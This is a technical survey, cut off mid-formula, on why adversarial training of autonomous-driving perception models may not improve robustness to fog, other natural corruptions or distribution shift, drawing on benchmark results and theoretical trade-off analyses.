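# Why adversarial robustness gains in driving models can fail under natural corruptions and distribution shift

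## Adversarial robustness, corruption robustness and distribution shift in driving models

A driving model is a neural network that turns data from a vehicle's cameras and other sensors into the positions of nearby cars and people, a path to follow, or a steering angle. Its robustness is how well it keeps performing when its input differs from its training data. Some researchers study adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input computed to make a model err. Others study natural corruptions, such as fog, blur or sensor noise, which nobody designed to fool the model, and more broadly distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, remarked that researchers often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness"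 as if they meant the same thing.

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a bright, dry afternoon, and its detector draws a box around a pedestrian at the kerb in the front camera's image. If an attacker can alter the image before it reaches the detector, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale may make the detector miss her, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Fog may also make the detector miss her, because it lowers contrast across the whole image and fades distant objects to pale grey. Engineers know how to train a model against the attacker's changes, but only tests in fog can show whether that training also helps in fog.

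### From sensors to steering

Developers connect sensors to vehicle controls in two main ways. In a modular system, a perception network finds vehicles, people and lanes, other software predicts where the road users will move, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many recent perception networks use a bird's-eye view, which combines several cameras into one map of the scene from above. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, list the format's suitability for the later prediction and planning stages as one of its advantages.

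An end-to-end driving model replaces most of that chain with a single network, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or a steering command. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) cites a visualisation showing that a steering network had learned patterns of lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. The design affects what a robustness test can measure. In a modular system, a tester can count the pedestrians that fog hides from the detector, but still has to find out whether the planner would have braked in time. With an end-to-end model, the tester sees a wrong path or steering angle but no direct sign of which object the model missed.

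### Attacks and adversarial training

An image x is a list of pixel values, y is the right answer for that image, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's output is. An attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the loss at x + δ large while keeping the size of δ within a small perturbation budget ε. Under the most common measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

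*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a cheap way of finding such a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign, +1 or −1. The attack therefore moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, using one backward pass through the network. In one of the paper's tests, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper's explanation is that networks behave too linearly, so many tiny changes add up. An attacker can change many values in a driving camera image. The images that Xie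 and colleagues use measure 1600 by 900 pixels, which with three colour channels comes to 4.3 million values.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here t counts the steps, α is the size of each step, and 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection Π moves any result outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value of 120 might rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stay there. It might also turn back halfway if changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign of its gradient, which single-step FGSM cannot correct for.

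Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which still defines adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

𝒟 is the distribution that the training images and their labels are drawn from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change to each image that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is over the network's parameters, which the developer chooses to keep the average loss low under these changes. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the network on the perturbed copies. Standard training drops the inner maximum and minimises average loss on the unperturbed images.

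Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues checked how well PGD approximates it. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. Their defended network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Such defences usually reduce clean performance, meaning performance on images with no perturbation or corruption. Accuracy under any particular attack can overstate a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may always be found. *RobustBench* (2020) therefore compares defended models under a standardised evaluation. It also found that robustness varies widely between classes of object, which a single overall figure hides.

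If the loss stays low for every δ in 𝒮, no allowed attack will fool the model. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the perturbations in 𝒮, which the developer chooses. Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞ limits and left richer descriptions of visual similarity to future research.

### Simulated corruptions and their scores

The effect of real fog on a detector is hard to isolate because a foggy recording rarely comes with a clear recording of the same moment. If the detector does worse on the foggy recording, the drop may be due to differences in the street scene rather than the fog. Many benchmarks therefore corrupt clear images by algorithm and keep the original labels.

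Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern with ImageNet-C. They applied fifteen types of corruption, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test. Their algorithm draws a new fog cloud for each image. Developers may not train on the benchmark's images, since it should measure how a model copes with degradation it has not met before. For a model f and corruption c, the score is the corruption error:

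$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

E is the share of images that the model misclassifies at severity s, and AlexNet, an older network, is the baseline. The average over the fifteen corruption types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 66% on fog, meaning it makes about two thirds as many errors there as AlexNet. But it also makes fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative version that subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. By that measure, the progress from AlexNet to ResNet was negligible, because the newer networks were better at recognising objects but lost about as much accuracy when the image degraded.

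Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, carried the same fifteen corruptions over to street scenes. If P is a detector's performance, they average it over all corruption types and severities and divide by the clean value:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\,\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

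Here c runs over the fifteen corruption types and s over the five severity levels, so the average covers 75 scores. On Cityscapes, a set of street images, the average precision of the widely used detector Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on corrupted ones, a third of its clean performance. On the simpler photographs of the PASCAL VOC dataset, it kept 60%. Michaelis and colleagues link the difference to the many small objects in street scenes.

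Xie and colleagues' benchmark for bird's-eye-view models, RoboBEV, has eight corruptions at three levels, some of them specific to vehicles. At the hardest level, one of these disables five cameras, and another gives each frame a five-in-six chance of being lost. Their mCE uses a driving model, DETR3D, as the baseline, and their resilience rate is the share of clean performance that a model retains. Multiplying the resilience rate by the clean score shows why readers need both measures. The table does this for DETR3D and a newer model, Sparse4D, using the nuScenes Detection Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects and placing them correctly.

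| Condition | DETR3D | Sparse4D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.422 | 0.544 |
| Fog | 0.391 | 0.388 |
| Dark | 0.279 | 0.251 |
| Snow | 0.191 | 0.226 |

Sparse4D has a large lead on clean images, but it loses that lead in fog, falls behind in the dark and regains part of the lead in snow. Averaging the results over corruptions would have hidden these differences.

Robustness comparisons also depend on the severity of the shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model that outperforms another at one degree of shift may not do so under a slightly stronger shift of the same type. In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), traffic-sign networks trained on heavy simulated snow did better than networks trained on light snow when tested in heavy snow, but slightly worse in light snow. A claim that a model is "robust to snow" therefore means little without the severity of the snow.

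Distribution shift also covers changes that no filter imitates, such as a new city or a different camera mounting. Machine learning classically assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by German research institutes, carmakers and suppliers, lists changing weather and camera setups among the reasons why this assumption fails in cars. Researchers can test models under such shifts with real recordings. For example, Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on clear-weather scenes from BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving videos, and tested it on rainy and snowy scenes. They did the same for day and night.

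### Worst case and average case

Both kinds of robustness can take the form of a success rate. For adversarial robustness, let the attacker choose a new perturbation for every image:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f;\mathcal D,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big]$$

For corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich take the average over a distribution C of corruptions:

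$$R_{\text{cor}}(f;\mathcal D) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here ℙ is probability, f(x) is the model's answer, and c(x) is the image after corruption c. The adversarial measure counts an image as a failure if a single δ causes an error, however unlikely that δ would be without an attacker. The corruption measure weights each failure by how often its cause occurs. Ideally, C would match how often fog, snow and blur occur on the roads in question. The benchmarks instead weight their corruption types equally, so heavy JPEG compression counts as much as fog in ImageNet-C.

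If every corruption changed each pixel value by no more than ε, a model's accuracy under the worst such change would be a lower bound on its average accuracy under corruption. Fog changes some pixels by much more than ε. Michaelis and colleagues also tested their detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, whose thickest fog has an attenuation coefficient of 0.02 per metre. Suppose a dark car 50 metres away has a pixel value of 40 in clear air, and the fog itself has a value of 200. About 37% of the car's light gets through (e⁻¹), so the pixel becomes 0.37 × 40 + 0.63 × 200, or about 141. That is a change of 101, more than twelve times an ε of 8. Even the thinnest fog in the set, at 0.005 per metre, changes the pixel by about 35.

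Adversarial training may still be useful outside its budget, because what a network learns from small perturbations may also help it under large ones. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes one proven case, in which greater resistance to ℓ2 attacks brings greater resistance to random noise. There is no such guarantee for fog. Houben and colleagues observe that the images adversarial training produces need not resemble anything a system would meet in use, though they can still improve a model's boundaries between classes.

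### Two failures under one name

When people say that adversarial robustness "fails" under fog or distribution shift, they may mean either of two things.

Adversarial training can make a driving model more robust to attacks without making it more robust to natural corruptions. In fog, for example, where no attacker is present, an adversarially trained model may perform no better than a standard one, or may perform worse.

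(b) An adversarially trained model resists attacks on clear images but resists attacks less well when the data distribution shifts. The attacker is present in both conditions. If 𝒟′ is the distribution of foggy scenes, R_adv(g; 𝒟′, ε) is smaller than R_adv(g; 𝒟, ε).

To detect failure (a), a researcher must take two models that differ only in their training and score both on the same corrupted images. The absolute score matters most. Adversarial training tends to lower clean performance, so an adversarially trained detector can retain a larger share of its clean score in fog and still miss more pedestrians than the standard one. Failure (a) is not inevitable. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, made a model's predictions substantially more stable under mild everyday changes such as noise, blur and tilting.

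Testing for failure (b) requires attacking images that have already shifted, which is done much less often. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) comes close. It started attacks from images outside the model's training dataset and tried to push the model towards a class of the attacker's choosing. These attacks succeeded against undefended models about as often as attacks that started from familiar images. Adversarially trained models resisted attacks that started from familiar images but were much less robust to the ones that started from outside images. This is good evidence that the protection can depend on the data, but weak evidence about weather, because the starting images came from other datasets, which differ from each other far more than a foggy street differs from a clear one.

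When (b) is measured, an image that the model already gets wrong in fog counts as a failure even without an attack, so R_adv in fog can never exceed plain accuracy in fog. A study has to report both figures; otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a low R_adv comes from weakened protection or poor visibility.

### Recorded drives and driving in the loop

The scores described so far all come from fixed images. An open-loop test of a driving model also uses fixed images. The tester feeds the model a recorded drive and compares each planned path or steering angle with what the human driver did. The model's decisions don't affect the next frame, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on a track or road, so its errors affect the next input.

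Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree in either direction. Suppose a model's error turns the car one degree away from its lane. At 20 metres per second, the car drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. After three seconds it is a metre off, and its camera views the road from an angle that may be rare in the model's training data. An open-loop test records the one-degree errors but not the drift. Conversely, a detector that loses a pedestrian for two frames and then finds her again scores lower in an open-loop test, but a car that tracks objects over time might still brake correctly. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, which makes them suitable for comparing training methods, but claims about collisions need closed-loop tests. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) lists in-the-loop, simulation, test-track and long-term vehicle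 tests among the ways to find and reduce hazards.

### Security hazards and safety hazards

Carmakers address deliberate attacks and natural conditions such as fog under different standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, such as a perception function that cannot cope with variations in sensor input or with diverse environmental conditions. A triggering condition, such as a particular kind of weather, turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. According to the standard, these factors matter especially for functions that use machine learning. ISO's stated scope for the standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

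Those fall under *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021), which ISO wrote jointly with the engineering association SAE International. It defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions and expresses risk in terms of how feasible the attack is and how much harm it would do. Mohseni and colleagues make the same distinction for machine learning, classing adversarial manipulation of inputs as a security concern and leaving it out of their account of safety.

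The split has a practical reason that resembles the difference between the two formulas. Fog occurs at some rate in a given region and does not adapt to the car, so a safety engineer can estimate that rate, test in fog and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An attacker searches for an input that works and tries another when it stops working. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to future risk, and the analyst assesses how hard the attack would be.

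Some cases are harder to classify. RoboBEV lists a dead camera as a natural corruption, but if the hardware has failed, it falls under a third standard, ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. A physical attack, such as a sticker that makes a detector misread a road sign, needs no access to the car's electronics, but it is a security matter because it is deliberate. The same network has to pass both safety and security reviews. Good results under attack can support the security analysis, but a crash in thick fog with no attacker is a safety matter, and engineers need evidence from fog to assess that risk.

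## Theory: what training against small perturbations covers

Adversarial training keeps a model's loss low under every kind of small change to an image, but fog makes one kind of large change. Theorists have tried to link the two through the size of the change, the model's errors on images with random noise, its accuracy on clean images and the features it relies on. Their results explain a good deal about noise and unfamiliar backgrounds, but they don't settle whether an adversarially trained model will do better or worse in fog.

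### The size of the change

If the 4.32 million values of a 1600 by 900 camera image run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. A simple model of white fog mixes every value x with white:

$$x' = (1-t)\,x + t$$

Here t is the fog's density at that pixel, from 0 for clear air to 1 for solid white. At half density, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.7, a change almost ten times the budget and similar to that of the dark car in the earlier example. In the thickest fog of Foggy Cityscapes, t reaches one half for objects about 35 metres away, and a value of 0.4 stays within the budget only if the object is less than 2.7 metres from the camera.

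A budget large enough to cover half-density fog also allows changes that no training can overcome. This fog changes a black pixel by 0.5, so covering it on every possible image requires a budget of at least 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no model can correctly classify one grey image as both an empty road and a pedestrian.

The model may still work in fog, even without a guarantee there. Suppose a toy detector reports a pedestrian when the background is brighter than the figure by more than some threshold. The pedestrian has an average brightness of 0.4 and the background 0.7. The attacker's best move is to brighten the pedestrian and darken the background by 0.031 each.

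| Condition | Pedestrian | Background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Clear, with attack | 0.431 | 0.669 | 0.237 |
| Half-density fog | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.150 |
| Half-density fog, with attack | 0.731 | 0.819 | 0.087 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the detector resists every attack in clear air and misses the pedestrian in fog. With a threshold of 0.1, it finds her in fog, but an attacker who failed in clear air can now hide her. With a threshold of 0.05, it finds her in all four conditions. All three detectors resist every attack within the budget on the clear image, so a test of adversarial robustness in clear weather could not tell them apart. (A very low threshold has its own cost, since the detector will report pedestrians who aren't there.)

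### Errors in random noise

The proven link between ℓ2 attacks and random noise holds even though noise also changes the image by far more than the budget. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every value. They started with a linear model, whose decision boundary is a flat surface. Let d be the ordinary Euclidean (ℓ2) distance from a clean image to that boundary. Most of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and does no harm. Only the part that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The model makes an error when that number exceeds d, so its error rate μ in noise fixes the distance:

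$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the noise has σ = 0.1 and the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 away. The typical length of the noise vector is σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For the camera image, this is 0.1 × √4,320,000, or about 208. Random noise of that length causes an error 1% of the time, but a change almost 900 times shorter always causes one if it points straight at the boundary. Ford and colleagues gave the same calculation for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, where the ratio is just over 20. This ratio grows with image size because a larger image has more harmless directions for the noise to spread into.

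By this formula, if adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary from 0.233 to 0.4, the error rate in the same noise would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 30,000. A defence that really increases this distance should therefore also reduce errors in noise, at least for a linear model.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, and its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

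They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which requires no assumptions about the model. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same expression as before, and a flat boundary attains it exactly. A model with 1% errors at σ = 0.1 must therefore have an error within 0.233 of at least half of the noisy copies. The median distance can exceed 0.233 only if the model makes fewer errors in noise. The theorem covers attacks on noisy images, so it does not strictly limit robustness to attacks on clean images.

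A network can gain adversarial robustness without gaining any robustness to noise. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that resists small ℓ∞ attacks. But in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it scored 78.2%, against 96.9% for a standard network, and when random pixels turned black it scored 27.5%, against 81.4%. Ford and colleagues trace this to a shortcut that earlier work had described. The digits are almost purely black and white, so the network can learn to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones. Street images have many intermediate greys, so this particular shortcut is unlikely to work on them.

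This mathematics assumes that noise points in random directions, so it doesn't apply to fog, which pushes every value towards white. If every value in the camera image were 0.4, half-density fog would move the image a distance of about 620. That move is harmless if the boundary runs parallel to it, but if the boundary is perpendicular, the image ends up far on the wrong side, and increasing the distance to the boundary from 0.233 to 0.4 makes no difference. The distance to the boundary can be calculated from a model's error rate in noise, but the boundary's angle to the fog direction can't.

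Ford and colleagues also tested standard and adversarially trained networks on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five severity levels.

| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 |
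| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 |
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 |

The overall average rises by almost five points, while accuracy in fog falls by almost eighteen. Lower clean accuracy cannot account for the whole loss, because the gap widens as the fog thickens. The adversarially trained network is 8 points behind in the lightest fog (86.8% against 94.9%) and 32 points behind in the thickest (44.2% against 76.6%). The opposite results for noise and fog may be explained by spatial frequency, since noise changes neighbouring pixels independently while fog changes large areas smoothly.

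A network that Ford and colleagues trained on mild Gaussian noise instead of attacks showed the same pattern, with 91.1% accuracy on speckle noise and 71.5% in fog, so the loss in fog is not specific to adversarial training. On the larger ImageNet photographs, where they had no adversarially trained network to test, training on noise lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 51.0% to 39.6%. The size of this drop can depend on how the image files are stored. On the benchmark's published images, which JPEG compression had altered slightly, accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 40.3%.

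Ford and colleagues conclude that improvements in adversarial robustness should be accompanied by better performance under more general and realistic corruptions. Their evidence supports this well for noise and fairly well for blur. Their fog and contrast results contradict it as a general rule, so they recommend testing defences on many corruptions.

### Why a robust model may give up clean accuracy

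The loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training is sometimes unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem in which any sufficiently robust classifier has to pay this price. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. The other d features are weak. Each is a normal variable with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is a small positive number:

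$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will use that average because it is more accurate than x₁.

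An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y and the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same budget can't flip the sign of x₁, which would take a shift of more than 1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

One might hope to combine the two and get 99% on clean data while keeping most of the protection. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is impossible. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, where δ is now its permitted error rate, its accuracy under this attack is at most

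$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%. The limit comes from inputs where x₁ is positive and the weak features lean negative. On clean data, this pattern mostly occurs when the label is −1 and x₁ is wrong, so a classifier has to answer −1 to exceed 95% accuracy. Under attack, the same pattern occurs when the label is +1, x₁ is right and the attacker has reversed the weak features. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, and the second is 19 times as common as the first. More training data won't help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

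Measured accuracy on photographs falls similarly, although photographs are not built this way. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several ℓ∞ budgets. Clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with standard training to 89.6% with a budget of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255, but accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from zero to 41.9%.

The trade-off disappears or shrinks under several conditions. In the example, it disappears if the reliable feature is always right (p = 1) or if the attacker's budget is small enough. If the attacker can move each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features still has a mean of 0.02y and is right 97.7% of the time, more often than x₁ is.

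A more general condition is that the classes lie far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every perturbation of size up to r. The weak features above do not meet this condition because their distributions overlap, but real photographs may well meet it. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the separations measured on several image datasets are large enough for the usual perturbation budgets. However, the proof only establishes that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it.

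The separation also depends on the weather. Uniform fog of density t multiplies every difference between two images by 1 − t. If two classes are 0.2 apart in clear air, a classifier can protect against perturbations of up to 0.1. At 90% density the classes are only 0.02 apart, so no classifier can guarantee protection beyond 0.01, which is less than 8/255 (about 0.03). Thick fog can therefore create a trade-off that is absent in clear air.

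In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) studied how much clean accuracy a robust classifier must lose by comparing the best possible standard classifier with the best possible robust one. Under certain conditions, the gap in clean accuracy grows with the square of an ℓ∞ budget in the worst case, so halving a small budget should cut the gap to about a quarter. The CIFAR-10 networks above lost 12.6 points at 8/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 2.6 at 2/255, so each halving cut the loss to a little less than half rather than a quarter. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues note that practical algorithms rarely reach the near-perfect accuracy that the theory allows.

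Part of the remaining loss may come from too little data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the amount of training data is very important for learning robust classifiers that generalise. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a problem in which the gap narrows as the training set grows, and robust self-training mostly closes it. In robust self-training, a standard model labels extra unlabelled examples, and the developer trains a robust model on them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this method removes the trade-off in linear regression when the perturbations leave the right answers unchanged. The method also lowered clean error in the paper's experiments.

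Tsipras and colleagues observed almost the reverse when they varied the size of the training set. With few examples, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, but with more examples it gave lower clean accuracy than standard training. These results can both hold, because adversarial training can help a model that has too little data to learn the task otherwise, and can also stop a model with plenty of data from using fragile but informative features. Robust self-training may suit carmakers because they can collect a great deal of unlabelled video, though these proofs concern much simpler problems than driving.

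The effect of fog on each classifier depends on which features it leaves intact. Suppose a fog makes x₁ useless but spares the 10,000 weak features. The robust classifier drops to 50%, which is chance, while the standard one stays at 99.9%. If the fog instead wipes out the weak features and spares x₁, the robust classifier keeps its 95% and the standard one drops to 50%. In this example, "robust" means only that a perturbation within a small budget cannot reverse x₁, and fog may damage quite different features than an attacker would.

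### Reliance on spurious features

A robust feature can also be spurious, such as the background behind an object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out when adversarial training pushes a model towards such features. They used linear regression, in which the model multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. The true answer depends only on the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones, but a model with the right weights on the core features gains nothing by using the spurious ones.

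For normally distributed data, Moayeri and colleagues proved that the adversarial loss has a simple form. Let θ be the model's weights, σ_θ the standard deviation of its prediction error without an attack, and ε the budget in the ℓp norm. Then

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². With no attacker, ε is zero and the loss is just σ_θ². With an attacker, the extra term is ε‖θ‖_q, which is the furthest the attacker can move the prediction. Adversarial training therefore accepts somewhat larger ordinary errors in exchange for a smaller ‖θ‖_q.

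The type of budget determines which norm of the weights counts. Against an ℓ1 attacker, who has a limit on the total change, it is the largest single weight. Against an ℓ2 attacker it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and against an ℓ∞ attacker it is the sum of their absolute values. Take the extreme case of three spurious features that are perfect copies of one core feature during training. The model can give the core feature a weight of 1, or it can give all four features a weight of 1/4. On clean training data the predictions are identical, but the attacker's power differs:

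| Attacker's norm | Core feature only | Spread over all four |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | 0.25ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.5ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget among the features, so the model gains by spreading its weights. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so spreading brings no benefit. But ℓ∞ training also favours a spurious feature if it has a larger scale than the core one. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it gives the same prediction as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the attacker can move that prediction by only ε/3 instead of ε.

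Real correlations are imperfect, so Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a model with two core and three spurious features. Reliance on the spurious features grew with the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, but under ℓ∞ it grew only when they scaled those features up. They then compared an adversarially trained model that could use all five features with one that could use only the core features. The five-feature model was consistently more vulnerable when they disturbed the correlations. They acknowledge that the theory separates core and spurious features completely, whereas in a photograph the same pixels can carry both. They also acknowledge that it analyses the expected loss and leaves out the effects of a finite training set.

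They tested the idea on twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for each of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and on standard networks of the same two designs. On ImageNet-9, which artificially swaps image backgrounds, they measured how much accuracy a network lost when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more than the standard ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget had a relative accuracy loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard version. On Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and water birds onto land or water scenes, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than the standard ones.

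The difference between the norms agrees with the theory, though imperfectly. In another set of larger networks, some ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds below the level in standard networks, and Moayeri and colleagues say that their theory does not explain this. The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is weakest for ℓ∞ training, which most resembles the attacks described so far because the usual budget of 8/255 is an ℓ∞ budget.

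Another experiment in the same paper shows why a robust network might use a spurious feature. CIFAR-10 images were tinted slightly red or green according to their class, and networks were trained on them in the ordinary way. The more reliable the tint, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test images had the same tint. A driving model might similarly learn that pedestrians appear near striped crossings. If the stripes are harder for an attacker to erase than a person's outline, adversarial training could make the model rely more on the stripes. The model would then do worse in a city with different markings.

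*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains the general point in causal terms. A model can improve its accuracy on one distribution by using any useful correlation, but robustness to new environments requires features that stay predictive when the environment changes. Adversarial training targets a different requirement, stability under small changes to the input.

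Moayeri and colleagues also claim that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shifts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations. They tested this with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings, and with ImageNet-C. Relative to their clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks did worse than standard ones on ObjectNet and about equally well on ImageNet-C. But the ImageNet-C test covered only noise, blur and digital corruptions, not fog or snow. The CIFAR-10 losses that Ford and colleagues found in fog are hard to reconcile with the claim, because their fog leaves each object in its original surroundings. Reliance on spurious features could plausibly explain failure in a new city, but it probably doesn't fully explain failure in fog.

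### A theorem about errors outside the protected sets

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, approached the problem from robotics. They replaced the small region around each training image with any set of inputs that a developer wants to protect, which they call a safety domain. For example, a domain might contain every laser scan with an object directly in front of the robot, and the required answer would be anything except "forward". Safety-domain training minimises

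$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \max_{\tilde x\in D_i} L\big(z_i,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)$$

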